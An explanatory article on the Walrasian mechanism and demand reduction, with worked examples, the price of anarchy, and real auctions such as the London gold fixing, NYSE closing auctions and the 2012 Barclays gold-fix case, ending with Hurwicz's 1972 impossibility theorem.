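# How misreported demand affects the Walrasian mechanism

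## Market clearing at one price, and how a buyer gains by asking for less

The Walrasian mechanism sells goods at prices that balance supply and demand. Buyers report what they would want at each possible price, an auctioneer finds prices at which the reported demand matches the supply, and everybody trades at those prices. Stock exchanges compute their opening prices in much the same way. The mechanism is named after the French economist Léon Walras. According to *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019), he studied such markets in 1874 and also proposed a process for reaching these prices. Prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where demand is below supply, and nobody trades until the market clears. Economists still use his word for this process, *tâtonnement*, which is French for groping or trial and error.

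If buyers report truthfully, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other division of the goods would be worth more to those who receive them. But each buyer's report helps set the price as well as determining what that buyer gets. A buyer who wants several units may therefore do better by asking for fewer, because the price falls on the units the buyer still wins. Economists call this *demand reduction*. Some goods may then go to people who value them less, and economists and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to work out how much value can be lost this way.

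### Values, demand and clearing prices

A seller has a set $M$ of indivisible items to sell to a group of buyers. A buyer's *valuation* $v$ assigns to each bundle of items $S$ the most the buyer would pay for it. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, since the buyer can throw it away. Two simple kinds of valuation recur throughout the theory. A buyer with *unit demand* has use for only one item and values a bundle as much as the best item in it. A buyer with an *additive* valuation values a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

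Give each item $j$ a price $p_j$, and write $p(S)$ for the total price of the items in $S$. The buyer's *utility* from buying $S$ is value minus payment, $v(S) - p(S)$. This definition excludes buyers who run out of money and buyers whose willingness to pay depends on how much they have already spent on other things. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) explicitly assumes that buyers have enough money for budgets never to matter.

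A buyer's *demand* at given prices is the bundle with the highest utility, or all such bundles if several tie. A buyer who values a lamp at 5 and faces a price of 5 is equally happy with or without it, so both outcomes count as demanded. Ties matter because rising prices tend to stop where some buyer becomes indifferent.

A *Walrasian equilibrium*, or competitive equilibrium, consists of a price for every item and a division of the items among the buyers. Each buyer must receive a bundle they demand at those prices, and any unsold item must have a price of zero. Many prices may meet these conditions. With one lamp and two buyers who value it at 5 and 3, every price from 3 to 5 clears the market. Below 3 both buyers want the lamp, and above 5 neither does.

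*Welfare* is the sum of the buyers' true values for what they receive. It also equals the buyers' utilities plus the seller's revenue, because the seller gets whatever the buyers pay. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) points this out for the sale of a single item. A treasury selling bonds may care a lot about revenue, but welfare depends only on how much the buyers value the bonds they receive.

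### The first welfare theorem

The case for clearing prices rests on the *first welfare theorem*: any Walrasian equilibrium divides the items in a way that maximizes welfare. When buyers' utility is value minus payment, the proof takes only a few lines, and Paes Leme gives it in *Gross Substitutability* as follows.

Let buyer $i$ receive $S_i$ in equilibrium at prices $p$, and let $T_i$ be the same buyer's share under any other division. Since the buyer demands $S_i$, it must be at least as good as $T_i$ at these prices:

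$$v_i(S_i) - p(S_i) \;\ge\; v_i(T_i) - p(T_i).$$

Now add this up over all buyers. On the left the payments total $p(M)$, the price of the entire stock, because buyers take every item whose price is above zero. On the right they total at most $p(M)$, because no division can hand out more than the entire stock. Hence

$$\sum_i v_i(S_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i v_i(T_i) + \Big(p(M) - \sum_i p(T_i)\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i v_i(T_i),$$

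and the other division is no better. The number of buyers plays no part in the argument, and neither does the route by which the prices came about.

When applied to reported valuations $b_i$, the same proof shows only that the outcome maximises $\sum_i b_i(S_i)$, the welfare that buyers claim. Early work on markets avoided this problem by assuming *price-taking*, which means that each buyer acts as if their own report had no effect on prices. Price-takers have no reason to misreport their demand, so their claimed welfare equals their real welfare.

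The theorem also assumes that clearing prices exist, which is not always true. Suppose the items are a left shoe and a right shoe. One buyer, the wearer, values the pair at 3 and a single shoe at 0. The other, a collector, values either shoe at 2 and gains nothing from a second. Welfare is highest, at 3, when the wearer gets both shoes. But the collector will buy nothing only if each shoe costs at least 2, and the pair then costs at least 4, which is more than the wearer will pay. Giving the collector a shoe cannot be an equilibrium either, because welfare would be only 2 and, by the theorem, every equilibrium maximizes welfare.

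Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), derive an exact test for this kind of failure from a result of Bikhchandani and Mamer. Clearing prices exist exactly when letting buyers hold fractions of bundles would not raise the maximum total value. In the shoe market, fractions raise it from 3 to 3.5. The wearer gets half of the pair, worth 1.5, and the collector gets half of a left-shoe purchase and half of a right-shoe purchase, worth 1 each, so no shoe is over-allocated.

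The usual way to rule out such cases is to assume that valuations satisfy a condition called *gross substitutes*. Under this condition, if a buyer demands a bundle and some prices then rise, the buyer still demands some bundle containing every item of the old one whose price did not change. The buyer who wears the shoes violates this, because raising the price of the left shoe can end the demand for the right one. Additive and unit-demand buyers satisfy it. Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that clearing prices always exist when every valuation has this property. Gul and Stacchetti proved in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes* (1999) that no larger class of valuations that includes the unit-demand ones has the same guarantee.

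### From reports to trades

With gross substitutes in place, the mechanism can run as follows.

1. Each buyer reports a valuation, which may or may not be the true one.
2. The auctioneer sets every price to zero.
3. At the current prices, the auctioneer works out which bundles each buyer demands according to the reports.
4. If it is possible to give every buyer a demanded bundle at once, the prices stand. If not, the auctioneer raises the prices of the over-demanded items a little and goes back to step 3.
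5. Buyers receive their bundles and pay the final prices. Nobody trades before this point.

The auctioneer does not have to collect full valuations in advance. *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities* (Gul and Stacchetti, 2000) presents an auction in which buyers announce in each round the bundles they want at the current prices. A buyer can misreport in this auction too, by announcing in every round what someone with a different valuation would want.

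Deciding which items are over-demanded takes some care when buyers want bundles, as an example from Gul and Stacchetti's paper illustrates. Two buyers, here C and D, value two items, here s and t, like this:

| | s alone | t alone | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer C | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Buyer D | 6 | 8 | 14 |

At prices of zero both buyers want both items, so both prices rise. When each price reaches 3, C becomes indifferent between t alone (9 − 3 = 6) and the pair (12 − 6 = 6). C no longer needs s, so only t is over-demanded and only its price rises. When the price of t reaches 4, C is indifferent between s, t and the pair, each giving a utility of 5. C still wants at least one item and D wants both, but there are only two items. An extra copy of either item would satisfy both buyers, so both prices rise together until they reach 6 for s and 7 for t. At these prices D is willing to take t alone,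 C takes s, and the auction ends. Welfare is 8 + 8 = 16, the maximum possible, and the seller collects 13.

These are also the lowest prices that clear this market. Gul and Stacchetti proved that their procedure always ends at the lowest clearing prices. Other versions of the mechanism pick higher clearing prices, but an ascending auction naturally starts from zero, and this version shows most clearly how a buyer gains by asking for less.

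### One item instead of two

Once buyers can choose their reports, the mechanism is a game. The standard prediction for a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, which here is a set of reports where no participant can gain by changing only their own. Babaioff and colleagues give a small market in which such an equilibrium wastes value. They write one of the values as $1+\varepsilon$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$. Lucier, Babaioff and colleagues use 1.1 in their slides for *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism*, which is easier to follow.

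There are two items. Buyer A wants only one and values either at 1.1. Buyer B has an additive valuation and values each item at 2. The best division gives B both items, for a total welfare of 4.

Suppose first that both buyers report the truth. At prices of zero, A wants one item and B wants two. The prices rise together because A would switch to whichever item was cheaper. When each item's price reaches 1.1, A is indifferent between buying one and buying nothing, so the market clears with both items going to B, who pays 2.2 and has a utility of 4 − 2.2 = 1.8.

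Now suppose B reports a value of 2 for the first item and 0 for the second. At prices of zero, B asks for only the first item and A is content with the second, so the auction ends immediately and B's utility is 2.

| | Both report truthfully | B asks for one item |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each item | 1.1 | 0 |
| Utility of A | 0 | 1.1 |
| Utility of B | 1.8 | 2 |
| Seller's revenue | 2.2 | 0 |
| Welfare | 4 | 3.1 |

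B gains only because B's own report moves the price. A price-taker facing prices of 1.1 would buy both items, because two bring a utility of 1.8 and one brings only 0.9. But B's demand for the second item also creates the competition for the first, so getting the second item, which is worth 2 to B, adds 2.2 to B's payment.

The new reports form a Nash equilibrium. A gets an item for free and cannot do better, because no bundle is worth more than 1.1 to A and no price is below zero. B could win both items only if each cost at least 1.1, since otherwise A would want to buy one, and B's utility would then be at most 1.8. With a single item, B can get at most 2, which B already has.

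The entire 0.9 drop in welfare comes from the second item, which was worth 2 to B but is worth only 1.1 to A. The seller's loss of 2.2 in revenue doesn't reduce welfare, because it is money that B no longer pays. If B had obtained both items for nothing, welfare would still have been 4.

In the market of C and D, suppose D, who paid 7 for item t, reports a value of 8 for t and no interest in s, while C still reports truthfully. Only t is now over-demanded at the start. Its price rises to 4, where C is content with s alone, and the price of s stays at 0. D's utility rises from 1 to 4, and the seller's revenue falls from 13 to 4. C still gets s and D still gets t, so welfare stays at 16. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because C would have to pay at least 8 to take t from D, and D cannot get t for less than the 4 it would add to C's bundle. A misreport can thus cost the seller most of the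 revenue without changing welfare, so whether it is wasteful depends on who ends up with the goods.

A's value for an item, $a$, which lies between 0 and 2, determines both whether B misreports and how much welfare is lost as a result. Truthful reporting gives B a utility of $4 - 2a$, and asking for one item gives 2, so B gains from demand reduction only if $a$ exceeds 1. Welfare is then $2 + a$ instead of 4, so little is lost if $a$ is 1.9. The loss is greatest when $a$ is barely above 1, because the second item then goes to someone who values it about half as much as B does. Babaioff and colleagues chose $a = 1+\varepsilon$ for this reason.

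Economists had found the same pattern in auctions of many identical units. In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel and Cramton (1998) wrote that with ordinary auction designs, large bidders reduce their demand for additional units "and so sometimes lose to smaller bidders with lower values." In the published version, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) stress that goods go to the wrong buyers because a buyer understates the value of some units more than others. If everybody understated by the same rule, the highest reports would still come from the people with the highest values. But a bid on a later unit can raise the price of every unit already won, so buyers understate later units more. For this reason, B reports the full value of one item and zero for the other, while A, who has no other purchase whose price a bid could raise, reports the truth.

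### The price of anarchy

The usual measure for comparing the damage across markets is the *price of anarchy*, which does not depend on the currency. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999, and auction theorists still use it, most recently in work such as *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026). It is the largest ratio, over all the markets under study, of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 means that every equilibrium in these markets achieves the best possible welfare.

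For A and B the ratio is 4/3.1, about 1.29. It approaches 4/3 as A's value falls towards 1, so the price of anarchy of the Walrasian mechanism is at least 4/3. Roughgarden and colleagues put equilibrium welfare in the numerator, so their ratio for this example approaches 3/4, and smaller numbers are worse.

The word "worst" in the definition matters even in this tiny market, because the market also has an efficient equilibrium, in which B reports truthfully and A reports no interest in either item. B gets both items for free, and welfare is 4. A could win an item only by paying 2, so it has no reason to report any demand. But A also risks nothing by reporting 1.1, and stands to gain from doing so if there is any chance that B will ask for only one item. This equilibrium is therefore less plausible than the inefficient one, which doesn't require either buyer to pass up a possible gain that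 carries no risk.

So far each buyer has known the other's values, which real bidders seldom do. A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* applies the same idea to buyers who know only the probability distribution of the others' values. Each buyer has a plan that assigns a report to every value they might have. In equilibrium, every report in the plan is the best on average, given the others' plans.

Roughgarden and colleagues illustrate this with a single item and a different payment rule, under which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the other bidder always bids half their value, a bid of $b$ (up to one half) wins with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ then has an expected gain of $(v - b)\cdot 2b$, which is largest at $b = v/2$, so the best reply is also to bid half. Because both understate by the same proportion,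 the item always goes to the bidder who values it more. If one bidder's range is instead 0 to 2, the bidder with the narrower range faces tougher competition and bids more for any given value, and so sometimes wins despite valuing the item less.

Under this kind of uncertainty, the price of anarchy is the ratio of expected optimal welfare to expected welfare at equilibrium. In either setting, a single example market is enough to prove that the ratio can be as large as 4/3, but an upper bound must hold for every market. Babaioff and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most 4 when buyers have gross-substitutes valuations and never risk paying more than their winnings are worth.

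## Gold price auctions and stock-exchange call auctions

Walras based his account of price adjustment on the exchanges of his day. His *Éléments d'économie politique pure*, first published in 1874, describes brokers at the Paris stock exchange dealing in a French government bond that stands at 60 francs. Their clients have given them orders to buy up to one price or to sell down to another. If the brokers hold more orders to buy at 60 francs than to sell, trading should in theory stop while the buyers' brokers bid a little more. As the price rises, some buyers drop out and some sellers come in, until the quantities demanded and offered match.

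A real broker who could fill an order at 60 francs had little reason to wait until the market cleared. Walras's theory requires this wait because early trades change what people still want to buy. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this objection in 1883. For the case of production, Walras later had participants write tickets that bound them only if the proposed prices cleared the market. When there are many goods, raising one price also changes the demand for the others. Walras thought these effects would largely cancel out, but in 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed markets in which prices cycle forever.

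Walras may never have described the auctioneer who sets prices in modern textbooks. Donald Walker and Jan van Daal, who published a new English translation in 2014, argue that an earlier translator turned Walras's *crieurs*, or criers, into auctioneers. On their reading, no central figure changes the prices. Real markets need a rule for who changes them, and the London gold market and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) have used different rules.

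### London gold since 1919

Babaioff and colleagues say that the London gold and copper markets and the NYSE opening use something like the Walrasian mechanism. Gold is the closest match because someone proposes one price after another. The London gold fixing began in September 1919, according to ICE Benchmark Administration's *Precious Metals Benchmark Statement* (2018), and an electronic auction replaced it after that company took over the benchmark in March 2015.

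In its last years the fixing was a closed conference call between five banks, held at 10:30 a.m. and 3 p.m. each business day. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the procedure in its *Final Notice* (2014) to Barclays, one of the five. The banks took turns chairing the call, and the chair started from the dollar price at which gold was then trading. Each bank netted its customers' orders and its own, then declared whether it was a buyer, a seller or neither at that price. If there were both buyers and sellers, the chair asked how many bars, of about 400 ounces each, they wanted to buy or sell.

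If the sellers offered 100 bars and the buyers wanted only 25, the chair lowered the price and asked again. Once the two sides were within 50 bars, the chair could declare the price fixed, and the banks split the difference among themselves. For example, if two banks were buying, three were selling, and the buyers wanted 25 more bars than the sellers offered, each buying bank took five fewer bars and each selling bank sold five more. Customers' orders were unaffected. A bank could change or withdraw its order at any time. If it needed time to recalculate, it called "flag", which stopped the chair from fixing the price.

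The present auction is held at the same times, but an algorithm has replaced the chair. ICE Benchmark Administration's *LBMA Gold Price and LBMA Silver Price Methodology* (LBMA stands for the London Bullion Market Association), revised in January 2026, describes the steps.

1. For 30 minutes before the start, participants can queue up orders, without yet seeing a price.
2. The administrator publishes a price, which the algorithm works out from market conditions and the orders so far.
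3. Participants have 30 seconds to enter, change or cancel the quantity they want to buy or sell at that price. Then order entry freezes.
4. If buying and selling differ by more than a threshold, normally 10,000 ounces, the price changes and a new 30-second round begins.
5. Otherwise the auction ends and everybody trades at the last price. The direct participants share any remaining imbalance equally, even those who placed no order.

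The normal threshold is 25 bars, or 10,000 ounces, half of what the old chair could accept. ICE's *IBA Gold Auction Specification* (2025) also sets a minimum price change of five cents and a minimum of three participants. According to ICE Benchmark Administration's *LBMA Gold IOSCO self assessment*, the administrator may pause an auction, raise the threshold if the auction would not otherwise finish, or cancel an order that compromises the process if it cannot reach the participant who placed the order.

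Both versions differ from the textbook mechanism in ways that affect misreporting. In the textbook, a buyer's answers must fit some valuation, so a buyer who asks for two bars at one price cannot ask for five at a higher price if other prices stay the same. A gold trader can do this because each round's answer replaces the last. The price can fall as well as rise, and the traders include sellers, who can gain by offering less just as buyers can gain by asking for less.

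Sharing the imbalance is a smaller departure from the Walrasian mechanism. If ten direct participants share 8,000 ounces equally, each trades 800 ounces it did not ask to trade, which could not happen in a Walrasian equilibrium. The threshold limits this error, and without one the auction might take many more rounds to finish.

Gold also trades elsewhere before, during and after the auction. A bank that buys too little in the auction can buy the rest minutes later at the current price. Understating demand is therefore less risky, because the bank does not have to go without the gold. But outside trading also limits how far an understatement can push the price, since other traders will buy in the auction if gold is cheaper there. The simple two-buyer markets used in theory have no such outside traders.

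### How a computer chooses the price

Stock exchanges trade continuously for most of the day but hold *call auctions* at the opening and the close. In a call auction the exchange collects orders for a time and then executes them together at one price. A *limit order* gives the worst price its owner will accept, and a *market order* accepts any price. The exchange doesn't have to propose prices in rounds, because its computer can calculate demand and supply at every price from the orders.

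Exchanges usually pick the price at which the most shares can change hands. The Federal Register (2026) gives this definition for NYSE American, a smaller exchange with the same owner as NYSE. Several prices may tie, so exchanges need further rules. Cboe BZX, another US exchange, chooses the price that maximizes the number of shares traded, then breaks ties by the smallest gap between buying and selling, and then by closeness to a benchmark, usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer in the national market. A footnote in the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) on opening auctions describes this procedure. BZX only considers prices between that best bid and best offer, and publishes the result before the auction so that traders can respond to it.

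A small order book shows how these rules work. In this example, prices move in whole dollars, and each trader's limit price is their true value for a share.

| Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|
| Fund: 500 shares at up to $103 | 300 shares at $100 or more |
| Bank: 200 shares at up to $102 | 300 shares at $101 or more |
| Dealer: 200 shares at up to $101 | 100 shares at $102 or more |
| | 200 shares at $103 or more |

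At $102, the fund and the bank together want 700 shares and sellers offer 700, so this is the clearing price. The fund buys 500 shares, which it values at $103 each, so it gains $500.

Now let the fund ask for only 350 shares.

| Price | Shares offered | Wanted, if the fund asks for 500 | Volume | Wanted, if the fund asks for 350 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 300 | 900 | 300 | 750 | 300 |
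| $101 | 600 | 900 | **600** | 750 | **600** |
| $102 | 700 | 700 | **700** | 550 | **550** |
| $103 | 900 | 500 | 500 | 350 | 350 |

The price with the highest volume is now $101, and the volume falls from 700 shares to 600. The fund gains $2 on each of 350 shares, or $700. It gives up $150 of profit on the shares it no longer buys but saves $350 on the others. The bank gains $200 from the lower price, while the sellers together lose $600, so the total gains from trade fall from $1,400 to $1,200.

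Half of this $200 loss arises because the seller who wanted $102 each for 100 shares now keeps them, although they are worth $103 each to the fund. The other half arises because the dealer now buys 50 shares that are worth $101 each to the dealer but $103 each to the fund. When a seller's stock is fixed and all of it is sold, only the second kind of loss can occur. Economists have studied auctions with strategic traders on both sides in detail since the 1980s.

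The fund needs detailed knowledge of the other orders in the book to profit in this way. If it asks for 400 shares, the volume is 600 at both $101 and $102. The gap between buying and selling is 200 shares at $101 and 100 at $102, so the tie-break picks $102, and the fund's gain falls to $400. A slightly smaller order would have lowered the price to $101. A trader who misjudges the other orders can therefore end up buying fewer shares without getting a lower price.

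### The market maker at the New York close

For each listed stock, NYSE appoints a *designated market maker*, a firm that must help keep trading orderly, if necessary by buying or selling shares itself. This firm runs the main auctions, at the open and close, and chooses the price rather than leaving it to a volume rule. If the firm cannot run an auction, NYSE's computer works out a matching price within set limits.

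The three main types of order at the close are market-on-close orders, limit-on-close orders and D-Orders (Lichoulas 2025, *NYSE Closing Auction*). Floor brokers enter D-Orders for their clients, with a price limit that other traders do not see.

From 3:50 p.m., ten minutes before the close, NYSE publishes information about the orders it holds and updates it at least every second if anything has changed. The information includes the number of shares that can be paired at a reference price and the number left over. The reference price is the last NYSE trade, adjusted if necessary to lie between the exchange's best bid and best offer. The Federal Register's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change Amending Rule 7.35 and Rule 7.35B* (2024) approved including D-Orders from 3:50 p.m. instead of 3:55 p.m., to give traders more time to respond. NYSE also announces an imbalance in on-close orders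 as "significant" if it is large compared with the stock's recent closing auctions and worth at least $200,000. For a stock in the S&P 500 index, large means at least 30 percent of the average closing size over the previous 20 trading days.

NYSE also publishes a *clearing price*, at which all the orders on the heavier side priced better than the reference price could trade. The market maker must choose a closing price between the two. Suppose the stock in the order book above last traded at $101 and the fund asks for 500 shares. Buyers willing to pay more than $101 then want 700 shares, but sellers offer only 600 at $101. The clearing price is $102, so the market maker may close anywhere from $101 to $102. NYSE guarantees that orders priced better than the closing price will trade, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 3 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2019),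 so a market maker who closes at $101 must supply the missing 100 shares.

In that case the fund would get all 500 shares at $101 without understating its demand, and would gain $1,000. At $102 it would gain only $500. If it cuts its order to 350 shares, buyers willing to pay more than $101 want only 550, sellers can supply them, and the range shrinks to the single price of $101. So whether the fund gains by cutting its order depends on what the market maker would otherwise have done. The fund cannot work this out, because the information NYSE publishes leaves out the hidden orders that the market maker adds just before the auction. In the textbook mechanism, by contrast, the reports alone determine the outcome.

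The permitted range can itself produce a bad price. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) on closing auctions gives the example of an exchange-traded fund whose holdings are worth $25.00 a share. Other exchanges quote it at $24.98 to $25.02, but the last trade on NYSE was at $25.25 and the clearing price is $25.30. Under the ordinary rule, the market maker would have to close between $25.25 and $25.30. The rule change lets market makers close outside the range for such products if their own calculation of the fund's value supports it. NYSE expects them to do so sparingly.

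Limits on cancelling orders make the reports more reliable. According to an undated NYSE fact sheet, traders may enter on-close orders freely until 3:50 p.m. After that, they may enter them only to offset a published imbalance and cancel them only to correct genuine errors. From 3:58 p.m. the system rejects all cancellations. NYSE has proposed ending the exception for errors, according to Eventus, which sells trade-surveillance software. With or without that exception, traders cannot withdraw an order after 3:50 p.m. merely because the published imbalance makes it look unattractive.

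D-Orders have been more flexible, and until July 2026 brokers could cancel them up to ten seconds before the close. NYSE then moved the cancellation cut-off to one minute before the close, but still accepts new D-Orders until the last ten seconds, according to a summary of the filing in PRIA's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026). A large buyer can therefore still reveal its demand late, but has less opportunity to show an order and then cancel it.

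### Barclays and the gold price of June 28, 2012

The best-documented false orders in a gold fixing were tied to an option payout rather than to buying gold cheaply. In June 2011 Barclays sold a customer an option for about $4.4 million. It would pay the customer about $3.9 million if the 3 p.m. gold price on June 28, 2012 was above $1,558.96, and nothing on that date otherwise. Daniel Plunkett, a Barclays trader, managed the bank's risk on the option. On the evening of June 27, he told colleagues in an email that he hoped for "a mini puke to 1558 for fixing", which the FCA understood to mean a drop in the price.

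The chair opened with a proposed price of $1,562. Heavy selling in the gold futures market, unrelated to Barclays, soon brought it down to $1,555. Plunkett began placing orders after the price had climbed back to $1,558.50, which was 46 cents below the level at which the option would pay.

| Time | What happened | Bars to buy | Bars to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:06 | Plunkett places a large sell order, and Barclays declares 130 bars for sale | 155 | 345 |
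| 3:07 | Plunkett withdraws the order | 155 | 215 |
| Before 3:09 | Other orders change | 155 | 45 |
| 3:09 | Plunkett offers 150 bars, and Barclays declares 100 for sale | 155 | 145 |

The first order made a price rise less likely, but it left far too much selling for the chair to fix the price at that level. Plunkett withdrew it to bring the imbalance closer to the permitted 50 bars. Other traders' changes then left much more buying than selling, and gold futures were trading at around $1,560, so the next proposed price would probably have been above the option's threshold. The second order removed most of this imbalance, and the chair fixed the price at $1,558.50 at 3:10.

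Barclays did not have to pay the $3.9 million, and Plunkett's trading book gained $1.75 million before hedging. Shortly afterwards, Plunkett paid a higher price to buy back the 60,000 ounces he had sold, and lost about $114,000, or $1.90 an ounce. The gain on the option was about fifteen times the loss on the gold.

The customer asked questions almost at once, and Barclays later paid the full amount. The FCA fined the bank £26 million for weak controls and an unmanaged conflict of interest between 2004 and 2013, without finding that the bank had acted deliberately. In a separate *Final Notice* (2014) to the trader, Plunkett, the FCA fined him £95,600 and banned him from regulated work. It also found that he had given the bank and the regulator an untruthful account of his reasons.

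Demand reduction works quite differently. The fund in the order book above understates what it wants and profits from the shares it buys in the auction. Plunkett offered gold that he had no wish to sell, lost money on it, and profited from a contract outside the auction. His payoff had an extra term,

$$v_i(S_i) - p(S_i) + g_i(p),$$

where $g_i(p)$ is what the outside contract pays at price $p$. Welfare bounds such as that of Babaioff and colleagues assume that there is no such term. With it, a trader may be willing to lose money in the auction, and a limit on how much participants will risk overpaying for their winnings need not hold.

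Total welfare is also a poor measure of the harm here, because it may have changed very little even though the customer lost millions. The $3.9 million was a transfer between Barclays and its customer, so it does not affect the total. Plunkett's sale lowered welfare only if some of the gold went to someone who valued it less than another trader did, and he bought the same quantity back soon afterwards.

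The electronic auction would record such orders much better. The platform separates banks' own orders from their clients' and keeps a full history, whereas Barclays did not formally record its traders' orders in the fixing until February 2013. But participants can still change and cancel orders within each round, so the auction relies on surveillance and penalties to deter this tactic.

### Orders before the opening in Paris

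If traders can withdraw their orders without penalty, the prices an exchange publishes before an auction may contain very little information. Bruno Biais, Pierre Hillion and Chester Spatt tested this in *Price Discovery and Learning during the Preopening Period in the Paris Bourse* (1999). From 8:30 a.m. until the opening at 10 a.m., traders at the Paris exchange could enter, revise and cancel orders. The exchange continuously published the price at which the market would clear if it opened then. This resembled Walras's process because nobody traded until the opening.

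The study compared two hypotheses. If traders were learning from one another's orders, the indicative price should predict the stock's later value without bias, so when it stood 1 percent above the previous day's close, the stock should on average end up 1 percent higher. If the early orders were noise, the indicative price should not predict that value at all.

Biais, Hillion and Spatt could not reject the hypothesis that indicative prices early in the morning were pure noise. As the opening approached, the prices became more informative and behaved as the learning hypothesis predicts. This fits the traders' incentives, because an order at 8:45 is not binding, while one still in the book just before 10 a.m. will probably trade.

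An opening price can be accurate even when traders do not report their full demand. If buyers and sellers understate their quantities by similar amounts, the price may hardly move even though fewer shares change hands. To measure the lost trade, economists would need to know how much traders really wanted to buy and sell, which an order book does not show.

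## Hurwicz's game of reported preferences, 1972 to 1982

Only the traders know how much they want to buy or sell, so a mechanism has to rely on what they report. In "On Informationally Decentralized Systems" (1972), the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked whether traders have good reason to follow the rules of the price mechanism when nobody can check their preferences. His interest grew out of an older debate about socialism, which *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) describes as largely about whether a central system could uncover information scattered among many people and use it to reach efficient outcomes.

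In 1960, Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. This gave the debate a common language, because a market and a planning office are both mechanisms. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared that year, early research mostly compared how much communication and computing different mechanisms needed, and left incentives aside until Hurwicz's 1972 paper.

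Economists already expected false reports about public goods such as clean air, because people who pretend not to care can still breathe it, as Paul Samuelson had pointed out in 1954. Hurwicz showed that the problem extends to ordinary goods. Thomson (1979) recalls in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* that most economists had thought these goods were largely free of it.

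Hurwicz called a mechanism *incentive compatible* if participants "would not find it advantageous to violate the rules", in the words of Ledyard's *Incentive Compatibility* (1989). The price mechanism's rule is that traders name the trade they like best at each price. A trader can break this rule undetected by answering as someone with different preferences would.

### Trading wheat for wine

Hurwicz's traders swap goods without money, so efficiency can't be measured by adding up money values. Instead, an outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome would make one trader better off without making another worse off.

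Suppose a farmer owns one unit of wheat and a winemaker owns one unit of wine. Each gets utility $x \cdot y$ from $x$ units of wheat and $y$ units of wine, so both need some of each good. Let $p$ be the price of wheat, in units of wine.

If the farmer sells $a$ units of wheat, she keeps $1-a$ and receives $pa$ units of wine. Her utility, $(1-a)pa$, is highest at $a = 1/2$, whatever the price. The winemaker likewise always wants to sell half his wine, which buys $1/(2p)$ units of wheat. If both report truthfully, the market clears at a price of 1. Each ends up with half a unit of each good and a utility of 1/4, and the outcome is efficient.

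Now suppose the farmer reports that wheat is always worth twice as much to her as wine, so her reported utility is $2x + y$. A person with these preferences would sell no wheat at a price below 2 and all of it at a price above 2. At exactly 2 she would sell any amount, and the truthful winemaker wants 1/4 of a unit of wheat and gives half his wine in exchange. The market therefore clears at 2.

The farmer now has 3/4 of the wheat and half the wine, so her true utility rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The winemaker's falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The lie also wastes some of the possible gains from trade. If the farmer swapped another 1/8 of a unit of wheat for 1/8 of a unit of wine, her utility would rise from 24/64 to 25/64 and the winemaker's from 8/64 to 9/64. Her lie is the seller's version of demand reduction, since she offers less wheat than she would like to sell at the price she gets.

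### The 1972 impossibility theorem

Hurwicz proved that, in an ordinary exchange economy, no mechanism can be both efficient and voluntary if truthful reporting must be best for every trader whatever the others report. A mechanism is voluntary if nobody ends up worse off than without trade. Ju (2001), in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, notes that Hurwicz's theorem concerned two traders and two goods. Serizawa (2002), in *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies*, extended it to larger economies.

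The market for wheat and wine is enough to show why. Take any mechanism that is efficient and voluntary according to the reports it receives, and let the farmer again report $2x + y$ while the winemaker is truthful. Efficiency now requires the winemaker to end up with twice as much wine as wheat. With any other mix, he would gladly swap a little at a rate that the farmer also claims to like. (He could also end up with all the wine and more than half the wheat, but by her report the farmer would rather not trade.)

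So the winemaker gets $q$ of wheat and $2q$ of wine, and the farmer gets the rest. According to her report, her share is worth

$$2(1-q) + (1-2q) = 3 - 4q,$$

while the wheat she started with is worth 2. Since trade must not leave her worse off, $q$ is at most 1/4. She therefore gets at least 3/4 of the wheat and half the wine, and a true utility of at least 3/8. In the same way, the winemaker can secure at least 3/8 by reporting that wine is worth twice as much as wheat.

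If both are truthful, however, every efficient outcome gives each trader as much wheat as wine. One of them gets at most half of each good, and so a utility of at most 1/4. That trader would gain by lying. The argument doesn't involve prices, so it applies to any mechanism in which traders report their preferences.

Asking traders for something other than their preferences, such as bids, does not help either. Suppose each trader had a best message to send whatever the others did. The traders could then report their preferences to a computer that sent those messages for them, and they would have no reason to lie to it. This would be a truthful mechanism with the same outcomes, which the theorem rules out. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*, and Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973.

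A mechanism can meet the other requirements if one is dropped. Without voluntary participation, for example, it could give everything to the farmer, which would be efficient and leave nobody able to gain by lying. Later theorems, which Ju reviews and extends, show that for two traders with a wide enough range of possible preferences, only such dictatorships are both efficient and truthful. Ju also gives an exception: if two risk-averse people agree on the probabilities of future events, and their total wealth is certain, an equal split is always efficient, so the mechanism doesn't need to ask about their preferences.

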